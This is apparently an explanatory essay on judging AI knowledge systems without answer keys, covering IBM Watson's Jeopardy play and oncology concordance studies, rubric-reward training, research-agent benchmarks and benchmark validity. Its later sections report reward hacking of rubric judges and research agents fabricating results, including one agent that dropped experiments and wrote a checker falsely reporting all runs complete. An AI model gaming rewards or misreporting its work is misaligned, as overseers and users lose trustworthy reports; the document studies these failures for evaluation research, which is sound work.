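where $b$ is the bet, $S$ is Watson's score, $p$ is its estimated chance of being right, and $V$ is its estimated chance of winning the game from a given score. A neural network learned $V$ from millions of simulated games. In one practice game Watson had $11,000, its opponents had $4,200 each, and it had already answered four clues in the category correctly, which gave a $p$ of 75%. The formula recommended a bet of about $9,300. With a $p$ of 45%, it would have recommended the minimum of $5.

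Watson actually bet $6,700, because the team had added limits on risk. For this bet, the limits lowered its estimated chance of winning the game by only 0.2 percentage points overall, but raised it by more than 10 points if Watson got the clue wrong. In simulations, Watson won 61% of games with simple betting rules and 67% with the neural network and live confidence estimates.

The game had official rules, but the team still had to decide part of the objective. The televised match ran over two games and had a prize for second place. The team debated how much second place was worth and settled on half the value of first.

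The first of those games ended with a Final Jeopardy clue in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a World War II battle. Both human players answered Chicago. Watson answered Toronto, followed by a string of question marks. *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* (Rashid, 2011) reports project leader David Ferrucci's explanation that Watson gave category names little weight because they are often puns or loose hints. Chicago was second on Watson's list.

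Accounts of Watson's confidence in its absurd answer, Toronto, range from 14% to about 30%. At either figure it would not have answered an ordinary clue, but Final Jeopardy requires a response. Watson bet and lost only $947 of its $36,681. Players bet before they see the clue, so Rashid's link between the small bet and Watson's low confidence in its answer can't be quite right. The bet must have come from Watson's estimate for the category, and Tesauro and colleagues list US Cities among the categories where that estimate was unusually low.

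Watson won the match with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. Some of that margin came from its speed on the buzzer, which has no value in cancer care. Watson received an electronic signal when the buzzers went live and pressed its button with a robotic finger. IBM considered this arrangement fair, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy*. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when Watson and two players of Jennings and Rutter's class all tried to buzz, Watson would be first about 70% of the time.

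### From clues to patients

The team had already seen that DeepQA needed retraining for new kinds of questions. In 2008 it answered over half of *Jeopardy!* clues correctly, but only about 35% of the simpler factual questions in TREC, a long-running research evaluation. After the team added some components and retrained the ranking model on TREC questions, it passed 60%, but the retraining depended on questions with known answers.

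Cancer treatment has few questions of that kind. A doctor starts from a patient's record, which may be long, incomplete or out of date. Several treatments may be acceptable, and the choice can depend on the patient's other illnesses, wishes and money. New trials can make last year's best answer wrong. Even after years of follow-up, nobody can see how the same patient would have done on a different treatment.

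Watson for Oncology, which hospitals in several countries tried in the 2010s, therefore gave a different kind of output. It sorted each patient's treatment options into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended" (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019, *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*).

Researchers mostly judged Watson for Oncology by concordance, the percentage of patients for whom its advice matched specialists' choice of treatment. The specialists were usually a hospital's multidisciplinary team, a group of surgeons, cancer doctors and others who plan treatment together. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine such studies covering 2,463 patients, and counted agreement when the team's choice fell in either of Watson's first two categories.

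Agreement was often high. At Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* found 91% agreement among 250 patients, though only 72% for stage II rectal cancer. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects results from elsewhere. In India, agreement ranged from 81% for colon cancer to 96.4% for lung cancer. A Thai study of 590 cases found 81% agreement on past cases and 80% on new ones, but the rates for particular cancers differed much more between the two groups. Agreement fell from 94% on past cases to 76% on new ones for rectal cancer, and rose from 56% to 78% for cervical cancer.

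Small numbers of patients may explain some of these swings. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019), for instance, included only 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer. In a study of that size, chance alone can move an 80% rate by ten points in either direction.

The definition of agreement also matters. The review *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* includes another program, Lung Cancer Assistant, which researchers compared with the treatments in patients' records. One version matched exactly in 57% of cases, or 79% when partial matches were included. A second version matched exactly in only 27%, but its total with partial matches was 76%, almost the same as the first. Counting "For consideration" as agreement is also loose, since a system can score well by putting many options in that category.

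### Why agreement is not patient benefit

Suppose a system recommends the treatment that specialists would have chosen anyway for 90 patients out of 100. It has changed nothing for those 90, except perhaps by saving time or reassuring a less experienced doctor. Any improvement in treatment has to come from the other ten. The system's concordance would be 90% whether it was right about all ten or dangerously wrong about all ten.

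High agreement may also be easy to achieve. A Parkinson's system that always suggested levodopa, the standard drug for the movement symptoms, would agree with neurologists about many patients without improving their care. A concordance study should therefore report how often a simple rule, such as following the published guideline, would have agreed with the doctors on the same patients.

Specialists also disagree with one another, sometimes for good local reasons. The Thai researchers often traced disagreements with Watson to regional guidelines, and a Chinese study attributed them mainly to cost. A treatment the patient can't afford is a poor recommendation even if a specialist in New York would choose it, so a low agreement rate in one country doesn't prove that Watson gave bad medical advice.

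Agreement between doctors and a program is also harder to interpret if the doctors see its advice before they decide. Breast cancer specialists agreed with a program called OncoDoc2 in 72.9% of cases without using it and in 93.4% when they used it. The increase doesn't show whether they made better decisions with its help or deferred to it.

Following patients over time is better than measuring agreement alone, but a simple comparison can still mislead. In *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) used past records to study both agreement and prognosis in stomach cancer. Doctors tend to depart from standard treatment when a patient is frail or has other illnesses, so patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice might live longer even if the advice had no value. A fairer test would randomly assign doctors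 or patients to use the system or go without it, then compare the results, as researchers have since done with medical chatbots.

### Why the cancer projects failed

Two cancer projects carried the Watson name, and accounts of the failure often treat them as one. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM on its own system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, and abandoned it after spending more than $60 million. Auditors from the University of Texas System reviewed the project in 2016. They criticised how the hospital had awarded and paid for contracts, and expressly gave no opinion on whether the system worked. The hospital had also moved to a new patient records system, which the Oncology Expert Advisor did not connect to.

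In 2018 the health news site STAT described internal IBM documents that listed "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson for Oncology, which specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had helped to train. In one case, the system suggested treating a lung cancer patient who was already bleeding severely with a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that this was a test and not a real patient. According to the documents, the errors occurred because the system was trained on a small number of invented cases. The documents show that the system made dangerous errors, but not how often.

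Poor data is the most direct explanation for errors like this. Watson had learned *Jeopardy!* from thousands of real clues with official answers, and a small set of invented patients is a poor substitute. Company executives also blamed a lack of data for the wider failure. But more hospital records would have solved only part of the problem. A record shows which treatment the doctors chose and what happened next, but not what a different treatment would have done, so it doesn't establish which treatment was best.

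With no right answers to use as the objective, IBM and the hospitals relied on specialists' opinions. A system trained on those opinions has little chance of improving on them, and testing it against similar opinions is unlikely to reveal that it hasn't. IBM also had a commercial interest in good results, and its staff helped write some of the research, including *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021). These problems don't make the agreement rates false, but a hospital could reasonably think a figure of 90% told it more about patients' prospects than it did.

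IBM's marketing explains the scale of the disappointment better than Watson's errors. IBM promoted Watson for medicine soon after the quiz show and signed up hospitals before anyone had shown that it improved patients' outcomes. The company reportedly spent $4 billion on its health division and sold it in 2022 for about $1 billion. More modest claims would have saved customers money but would not have changed the quality of Watson's advice.

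The best-documented problem at MD Anderson is that Watson fit poorly with hospital work. It had no link to current records, so even excellent advice would have been awkward to use. Poor fit also helps explain why a product trained in New York ran into trouble over guidelines and costs in Asia.

No study has separated these causes, and they probably differed between the two projects. The choice of objective doesn't seem enough to explain the failure by itself, since a system trained to agree with good specialists could still be useful in a hospital that has none. It probably did the most harm by making weaknesses harder to detect in testing. A weak version of Watson for Oncology could still agree with specialists about nine patients in ten, whereas the *Jeopardy!* team could see within minutes when a weak version was losing money in practice games.

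## Grading answers and research that have no answer key

Developers have no answer key for a knowledge system that writes reports or proposes research, just as IBM had none for cancer treatment. A common solution is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) check each answer against it. Developers can then train the system on questions that no simple program could grade, but the system can learn to satisfy the rubric while its answers get worse.

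### Experts who only want a high score

Stuhlmüller treats the problem as one of incentives. In his thought experiment, the experts who could answer a question don't care about the person asking. They only want the highest score that person will give them, whether it's a payment to a human or a reward signal for a model. He wants a scoring method that would make these experts as helpful as one who did care. As with the advice on laser eye surgery, the person asking can't easily check the outcome or the reasoning.

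He proposes splitting a question into smaller ones until the person asking can judge the answers, and calls this factored evaluation. Someone who can't tell whether eye surgery is wise can still read a recent clinical trial and decide which of two summaries of the risks is better. Experts then have a reason to answer the small questions well, and the person can use those answers to judge the next larger question.

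His organisation, Ought, tried this on people. The experts were people who had read a long article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. A judge who hadn't read the article had to choose between two experts' answers. One expert answered that the ship could never have worked, and the other that it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it. The second expert could point out that the television show *MythBusters* had built a boat out of pykrete. The judge could then ask whether the show's team thought pykrete would work at full scale, and compare two quotations from the article. One was about pykrete being bulletproof. The other was about the team building a small boat but doubting that anyone could build an aircraft carrier, so the judge could easily see which one answered the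 question.

Ought told one expert to be accurate and the other to trick the judge. Ought didn't yet reward the honest expert for winning, so the experiment was more a test of whether a judge could detect a lie than of whether the scoring made experts honest. Stuhlmüller gave no success rates but hoped to have fairly conclusive evidence for limited kinds of questions within about a year.

The Habakkuk question was also easier than most open-ended questions because the article contained the answer. Someone deciding whether a Parkinson's drug should go into a trial could split that question into parts too. A reader can check in a published paper how many mice the researchers treated and whether the mice moved better afterwards. But there may be no document that settles whether the drug will reach the human brain in useful amounts.

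### How a rubric becomes a training reward

A rubric splits up the quality of an answer much as factored evaluation splits up a question. Training with a rubric usually goes as follows.

1. A person or a language model writes a list of criteria for each question and gives each criterion a weight.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the question.
3. The judge model reads each answer and marks every criterion as met or not met.
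4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that were met and divides by the total weight.
5. The training update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

An answer that meets the first and third of three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2 earns 0.7. Some rubrics also list faults, and an answer earns credit for avoiding them.

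Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans this way. Carrying out every plan during training would have been too slow and expensive, so they took their criteria from published papers. One language model read each paper, described the goal its researchers started with, and listed 15 features that a good plan for that goal must have. A second model kept the best ten. This gave them 6,872 training goals from machine learning papers, and they built similar collections from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

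The judge was a frozen copy of the model from before training. It can usefully grade its successor because it is given the rubric, which the model in training doesn't see, and because checking a plan against a list is easier than writing the plan. The judge counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws and a reasonable cost. In early runs the plans grew much longer, since a longer plan is more likely to mention whatever the rubric contains. Goel and colleagues then set a strict length limit on the final plan but not on the reasoning before it.

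Machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing a model's plans from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of goals and approved 84% of the criteria. On the wider collections, a jury of leading language models found relative improvements of 12–22%.

The experts' preference is the better evidence, because their judgement was independent of the training reward. But they judged only machine learning plans, and nobody carried out the plans. The jury scored plans against rubrics written like the training rubrics, so its scores mostly measure improvement at what the model was trained to do. Criteria taken from a paper may also favour that paper's approach. For example, one goal was to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools, and one criterion required the plan to include trial and error. A plan that reached the goal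 without trial and error would lose that point.

### Full marks for a poor Parkinson's proposal

Suppose a funder wants a proposal for a testable treatment that might slow Parkinson's disease, and writes a rubric with one point for each criterion.

1. The proposal names a biological target and explains its link to Parkinson's disease.
2. It proposes a treatment that acts on this target.
3. It describes a trial with a control group.
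4. It states what the trial will measure and when.
5. It identifies a safety risk and a way to monitor it.

A knowledge system submits this proposal:

> Overactivity of the LRRK2 protein may damage the nerve cells that die in Parkinson's disease. The trial will recruit 20 patients. Ten will take a drug that blocks LRRK2 and ten will take a placebo. After six weeks, doctors will compare the two groups on a standard movement scale. Drugs of this kind may affect the lungs, so all patients will have regular breathing tests.

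The proposal earns five points out of five, but the trial would be almost worthless. Parkinson's disease progresses over years, so six weeks is too short to show that a drug has slowed it. Ten patients in each group are too few to separate a modest effect from chance. Even a clear improvement on the movement scale could be temporary relief of symptoms. The proposal also lacks a specific drug, evidence that the drug reaches the brain, and a check for whether someone has already run the same trial.

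The funder could add criteria for a minimum number of patients and a two-year follow-up. The next proposal might meet all seven criteria but recruit patients whose disease is too advanced for the drug to help. Listing what a proposal should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be bad.

### A bad judge and an incomplete rubric

A rubric score can be wrong because the judge misapplies the rubric. Suppose a proposal says only that "doctors will see whether patients improve", and the judge gives it the point for stating what the trial will measure and when. A better judge would not make this mistake. But even a perfect judge would give full marks to the proposal discussed earlier, because that error comes from what the rubric omits.

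In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5‑7B, on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT‑4o‑mini) or a strong one (GPT‑OSS‑120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results but played no part in training.

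Every 25 training steps, they measured judge error on the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. With the weak judge on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of this new credit early in training and 65% later. The model was increasingly learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges made three kinds of mistakes in roughly equal numbers: they gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it only implied what was required, or when it mentioned the general topic instead of making a specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

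Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues also tested other possible judges. One was Qwen3‑30B‑A3B, the model that Goel and colleagues trained and, as a frozen copy, used as their judge. It gave credit that the panel would have refused on 37.1% of medical criteria, compared with 4.8% for GPT‑OSS‑120B. The seven guidelines may have made Goel and colleagues' judge stricter, and the two groups may have used different versions of the model, but the figure is still a good reason to have doctors check the medical plans.

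For the second failure, the panel compared answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric, and rated them on 7-point scales. Training with the weak judge lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, while training with the strong judge lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31. With the rubric, the panel preferred the strong-judge model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions, but without it, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

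The reason may be that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, and less than 9% was on being correct or leaving things out. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation, because they didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance. They also ran each training setup only once, and language models made all the quality ratings, although the panel agreed with human experts about as well as human graders agree with one another.

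A clinical study published a few months later, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), found an even larger reversal. It scored a small model, Qwen3‑4B, before and after rubric training on two sets of criteria from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. The first set was specific to each case and resembled the training rubrics. The second, which the study calls appropriateness, covered the decisions that doctors agreed mattered most, such as whether an answer clearly sends a patient to emergency care. Training raised the score on the first set from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut the appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0. Two judge models, given no rubric, rated the untrained model's answer better in 66% and 94% of comparisons. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case,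 including one against burying the referral in text.

The study attributes the problem more to the addition in the reward formula than to the criteria. When a program adds up the points, a model that misses the one important decision can make up the lost points with easy extras. The researchers showed this by editing the model's answers from before training. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

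They then grouped the criteria without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none, so length alone wasn't the problem. The experiment is good evidence that adding up points causes some of the loss. But most of the loss remained, and Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics omit too much could account for much of it. Grouping wouldn't lower the score of the poor Parkinson's proposal, for instance, because it already meets every criterion.

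Rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. In the same study, both judges preferred the trained model's answers in writing and dialogue. A rambling essay may still contain several good paragraphs, but a long medical answer is a failure if it makes the instruction to call an ambulance hard to find.

### Repairs to rubric training

The full repair in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is called ProRubric. It sorts the criteria for a case into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. If two of a group's three criteria are each met half the time, independently, meeting the third earns a quarter of the group's weight on average. This removes most of the reward for meeting easy criteria in a stage that the answer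 otherwise fails. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels all of the group's credit for a fault such as delaying urgent care.

ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and slightly improved the score on the case-specific criteria. The untrained model scored 54.1 on appropriateness, so a patient might still have been better off with it. An older method, training the model to imitate example answers, raised appropriateness above the untrained model's score. However, imitation lowered the model's score on a medical exam from 65.2 to 59.5, while ProRubric left the exam score almost unchanged.

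Rubric dropout is meant to stop a model from relying on any one criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All the answers to a question were graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores remained comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, no longer earns a reward every time.

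Near-duplicate criteria in some rubrics weaken this protection. If three criteria mean almost the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a block, which raised the figure to 50% and improved results further.

They trained with a weaker judge and checked progress with a stronger one. For their largest model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. Late in training, the stronger judge's average was 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% when dropout removed half the criteria. In science, the averages were 50.4% and 57.4%. Scores still fell with dropout, but less steeply, and the peaks hardly changed. A developer who trained without dropout and stopped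 at the peak would therefore have done about as well.

It is hard to know when to stop training, because the training score keeps rising and the strong judge costs about 20 times as much to run. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal. The model writes some answers while it can see the rubric, and a program compares how likely the model was to write them with the rubric and without it. The gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric describes. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop.

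Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, looked at which parts of the score were rising. In chat training, the total rubric score went up while the score for conciseness steadily fell. They sorted the chat criteria into five kinds, such as factual reliability and communication style. Under ordinary scoring, a kind with many heavily weighted criteria dominates the total. Their method compares answers within each kind separately and then gives every kind equal weight. They tested it against dropout on Qwen3‑4B, with these average scores late in training:

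| Training method | Chat (Arena-Hard) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Medicine (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.8 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary rubric score | 67.4 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Dropout of 50% of criteria | 69.5 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Equal weight for each kind | 72.5 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

Equal weighting clearly beat dropout in chat and science but hardly differed from it in medicine, where the rubrics were already fairly balanced. Equal weighting can't account for a quality that no criterion mentions, so Xia and colleagues added a second reward from a model that predicts which answers people prefer overall. They first removed the part of that model's score that the rubric already explained. The second reward improved results further in chat, the only area where they tested it.

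The medical gains in the table call for some caution because HealthBench scores are themselves rubric scores. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the HealthBench score also rose while appropriateness fell sharply. The test of ProRubric was harder because the researchers kept the doctors' appropriateness criteria out of training. Anyone selling a repaired medical model should be able to show results from such a test, preferably judged by doctors.

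### Letting a scientist set the standard

Some newer systems go beyond planning research to running the experiments and writing the paper, so someone has to judge the finished work. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had the scientist who knows each problem best set the standard in advance. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, supplied 15 open problems that followed on from their own papers. One problem is to find how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails. For each problem, the scientist stated what a follow-up paper would have to achieve to count as a success. A language model turned these statements into detailed rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits.

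Each submission consisted of a paper, its code and its experiment logs, and had to pass three tests. Integrity meant that the work contained no fabricated or unverifiable claims. Completeness meant that it included the required files and records. Sufficiency meant that it met the scientist's conditions for success. The AI agents saw all these conditions before they started and had to satisfy every one, so a good literature review couldn't make up for a false claim.

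Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, and none of the 135 submissions passed all three tests. Of these, 114 failed the integrity test. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had never done. One agent, Claude Fable 5, left four planned experiments out of its schedule and then wrote a program to check its progress against that schedule. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete.

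The score of zero out of 135 somewhat understates the agents' scientific ability. Of the submissions, 128 lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan timestamped before the experiments began. A human scientist with a real discovery could fail for the same reason, and the study graded no human submissions for comparison. The judge found that 83 submissions missed the scientific targets, and the other 52 failed for other reasons. The best agent, GPT‑6 Astra, passed the integrity test on 11 of its 15 papers. If the pass mark were 90% of the items, four of its papers would have met the scientists' conditions for success. GPT‑6 Astra was also the judge and may have favored its own papers, so a different judge would need to confirm its lead over the other agents. Such a bias would make the failure of all its papers more convincing.

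### Unsolved problems and hidden findings

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) collects 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, where a careful reader can check a proposed proof step by step. Four judge models decided whether each submission had solved its problem, without a reference solution. GPT‑6 Astra had the highest average rate, 14.0%. But the judges credited it with 15, 13, 9 and 9 solutions, so some of them must have been wrong about some of the proofs. They disagreed proportionally more about GLM‑5.3, which one judge credited with one solution and another with six. All four judges also competed in the benchmark. Until mathematicians have checked the proofs, the 14% is better read as the share of problems with a promising proof than as the share solved.

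Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, avoided the need for such judgements by testing whether AI agents could rediscover known findings. They gave agents without internet access the main question from each of three recent machine learning papers but withheld the findings, which they had divided into 10 to 12 parts. Their system, Station, lets several agents choose their own lines of research and read one another's results. It rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average, compared with 15.4% for OpenAI's Codex Multiagent‑v2 and between 14.4% and 20.6% for versions of AI Scientist‑v2.

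One of the papers came out in 2025, so its findings may have been in the models' training data. But memorization can't easily explain Station's lead, because AI Scientist‑v2 did much worse with the same models. Du and Chung think agents without a clear measure of progress drift towards whatever is easy to investigate. Station counters this with a supervising agent that holds the others to their chosen direction, and with regular prompts to reconsider whether the work matters. When Du and Chung removed both features, rediscovery on one task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%.

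Rediscovery gives a fairly objective score, but an agent would get no credit for finding something true and important that the original researchers had missed. The method also works only for questions that somebody has already answered. It couldn't grade a proposal for a new Parkinson's treatment, though it could show that a system is good at the kind of research that leads to one.

### What a finished paper leaves out

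Journals have always judged research mainly by the written paper. In *The more you automate, the less you see* (*PNAS*, October 2026), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested whether the written paper is enough to judge research by AI systems. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which both run machine learning experiments and write them up. Preprints described both systems in the first half of 2025, so the systems were more than a year old when the study appeared.

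The researchers invented a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. Because the task was new, the systems couldn't have memorised any results for it. They then ran four tests.

- **Choosing benchmarks.** Each system had to pick four datasets from a list of 20. More than 80% of Agent Laboratory's picks were among the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across levels of difficulty until it saw the best previous score for each dataset, and then it favoured the easy ones.
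- **Looking at the test answers.** The researchers made 20% or 30% of the labels wrong at random, so honest work couldn't reliably score above 80% or 70%. Neither system clearly cheated by this measure. Both often shrank the dataset or made up new data, however, and didn't mention it in the paper.
- **Choosing a measure of success.** The systems had two equally valid measures that gave different results. They showed no clear sign of picking the more flattering one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure came first in its instructions, and The AI Scientist v2 often ignored both and used something else.
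- **Choosing which result to report.** Each system had five candidate results to choose from. The researchers reversed the candidates' ranking on held-out data, which scientists set aside for a final check, and left everything else unchanged.

The last test revealed the most serious fault, which is that both systems use held-out data to choose a result. A system should choose before it looks at that data, because choosing by it makes the result look better than it would on new cases. Reversing the candidates' ranking on the held-out data should therefore have changed nothing, but Agent Laboratory's rate of choosing the candidate that was best on the other data fell from 78.5% to 43.5%, and The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate nearly half the time. Both systems score candidates with a language model whose input includes the held-out results, so their builders had in effect made the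 final check part of the selection objective.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether another language model could detect faults like these. Half of the cases had a fault, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The model was right 53.7% of the time when given only the finished paper, and 81.5% of the time when also given the code and full logs. It would probably do worse on faults that nobody had anticipated, because the model was given written rules for the particular faults it was looking for, and the researchers had planted some of them. But the difference is large, and it makes sense, since a paper that leaves out the failed experiments also leaves out the evidence a reviewer would need to detect the fault.

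The two systems are older, so their exact failure rates are a poor guide to current agents, but Lee and colleagues found the same kinds of problems, mismatched code and false claims of completed work, in agents from the summer of 2026. GPT‑6 Astra did better, with 11 honest papers out of 15, but a journal would be unlikely to accept work from a human researcher who misreported four papers in 15.

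Few developers publish the records reviewers need. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems and found that the code was public for 83% of them, but the execution records or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38%. Luo and colleagues want journals to require complete logs and code with every AI-produced paper, which seems a modest requirement because the system can save them automatically.

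Logs will help less with research on a disease such as Parkinson's. Lee and colleagues chose only problems that an agent could finish in code, where the logs can record every step. A treatment for Parkinson's has to be tested in cell cultures, animals and patients, and a log can't show whether a technician mixed up two samples or a patient stopped taking the pills.

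## Testing whether a benchmark score predicts use

A hospital choosing a knowledge system rarely sees records of the system's earlier work. It is more likely to see a benchmark score, such as 90% on a set of medical questions, and has to decide what that score implies for its own doctors and patients. Psychologists have long had this problem with tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They say a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what its makers claim it measures.

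Suppose a company publishes 300 multiple-choice questions about Parkinson's disease, most of them from medical licensing exams. It claims that a system's score shows how well the system can help a family doctor care for patients with the disease. The questions look relevant, which psychologists call face validity, but that is weak evidence for the claim. Testing it properly means defining the quality being measured, sampling tasks that represent that quality, comparing the benchmark scores with scores on other tests, and checking whether the benchmark scores predict results in use.

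### Defining the quality and sampling the tasks

Looking after patients with Parkinson's takes several abilities. A family doctor has to suspect the disease, know when to call in a neurologist, notice side effects such as hallucinations, and avoid drugs that worsen the symptoms, such as some common nausea drugs. A system could be excellent at suspecting the disease but still recommend one of those drugs, so the company should report a separate score for each ability. It should also state which topics the questions leave out, such as brain surgery.

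Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often researchers take this kind of care. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. They used a language model to narrow these to 522. Then 29 experts reviewed those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

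About 78% of the papers defined the quality they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53% gave evidence for the benchmark's construct validity.

These counts describe what the papers report, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody has shown that it is. When two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, and none of the papers is later than 2024. Still, nearly half of these papers give no evidence that the benchmark measures what its makers claim.

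At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on convenience sampling, taking whatever questions were easy to get. Bean, Kearns and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers. The Parkinson's set has a similar weakness. In a licensing exam, the question writer has already picked out the relevant facts, and exactly one option is right. A real patient may complain of a stiff shoulder and not think to mention that he has lost his sense of smell.

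The company could instead collect the questions that family doctors sent to several neurology clinics over a year, sort them by type, and draw some at random from each type. It should also ask some questions in several wordings, because language models are sensitive to small changes in phrasing. A few hundred questions chosen this way may be more informative than thousands of exam questions.

### Comparing the score with other tests

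If the set really measures knowledge of Parkinson's care, models that do well on it should also do well on other tests of Parkinson's care. This is convergent validity. The scores should agree less with tests of something else, which is discriminant validity. One common measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If $n$ models take two tests, and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

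$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The result is 1 when the two tests rank the models identically and −1 when one ranking reverses the other. The table below shows invented ranks for five models, with the last column ranking them by how often family doctors who used them made the right decision.

| Model | Parkinson's set | Second Parkinson's test | Mathematics test | Doctors' decisions |
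|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Correlation with the Parkinson's set | | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The Parkinson's set has a correlation of 0.9 with the second Parkinson's test, but the mathematics test does equally well, so the Parkinson's set may mostly reflect which models are stronger in general. Its scores also don't predict the doctors' decisions, though five models are far too few to be sure. Two unrelated rankings of five models would have a correlation of at least 0.9 about one time in 24.

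In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues made this comparison with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Of these benchmarks, 17 were meant to measure capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 aspects of safety such as bias. The researchers gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label and calculated the rank correlation for every pair. They left out eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because the answer format distorted the rankings.

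Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed well, but they often agreed just as well with benchmarks that had a different label. To check this on individual questions, Desai and colleagues used a model from educational testing in which each system has an ability $\theta$, each question has a difficulty $b$, and

$$P(\text{right answer}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula once with a single ability per system and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then compared how well the two versions predicted held-back answers, measured by the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark improved this by only 0.011 on average. The improvement for two reasoning benchmarks was 0.016,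 so "reasoning" and "knowledge" hardly seem to be different things as these tests measure them.

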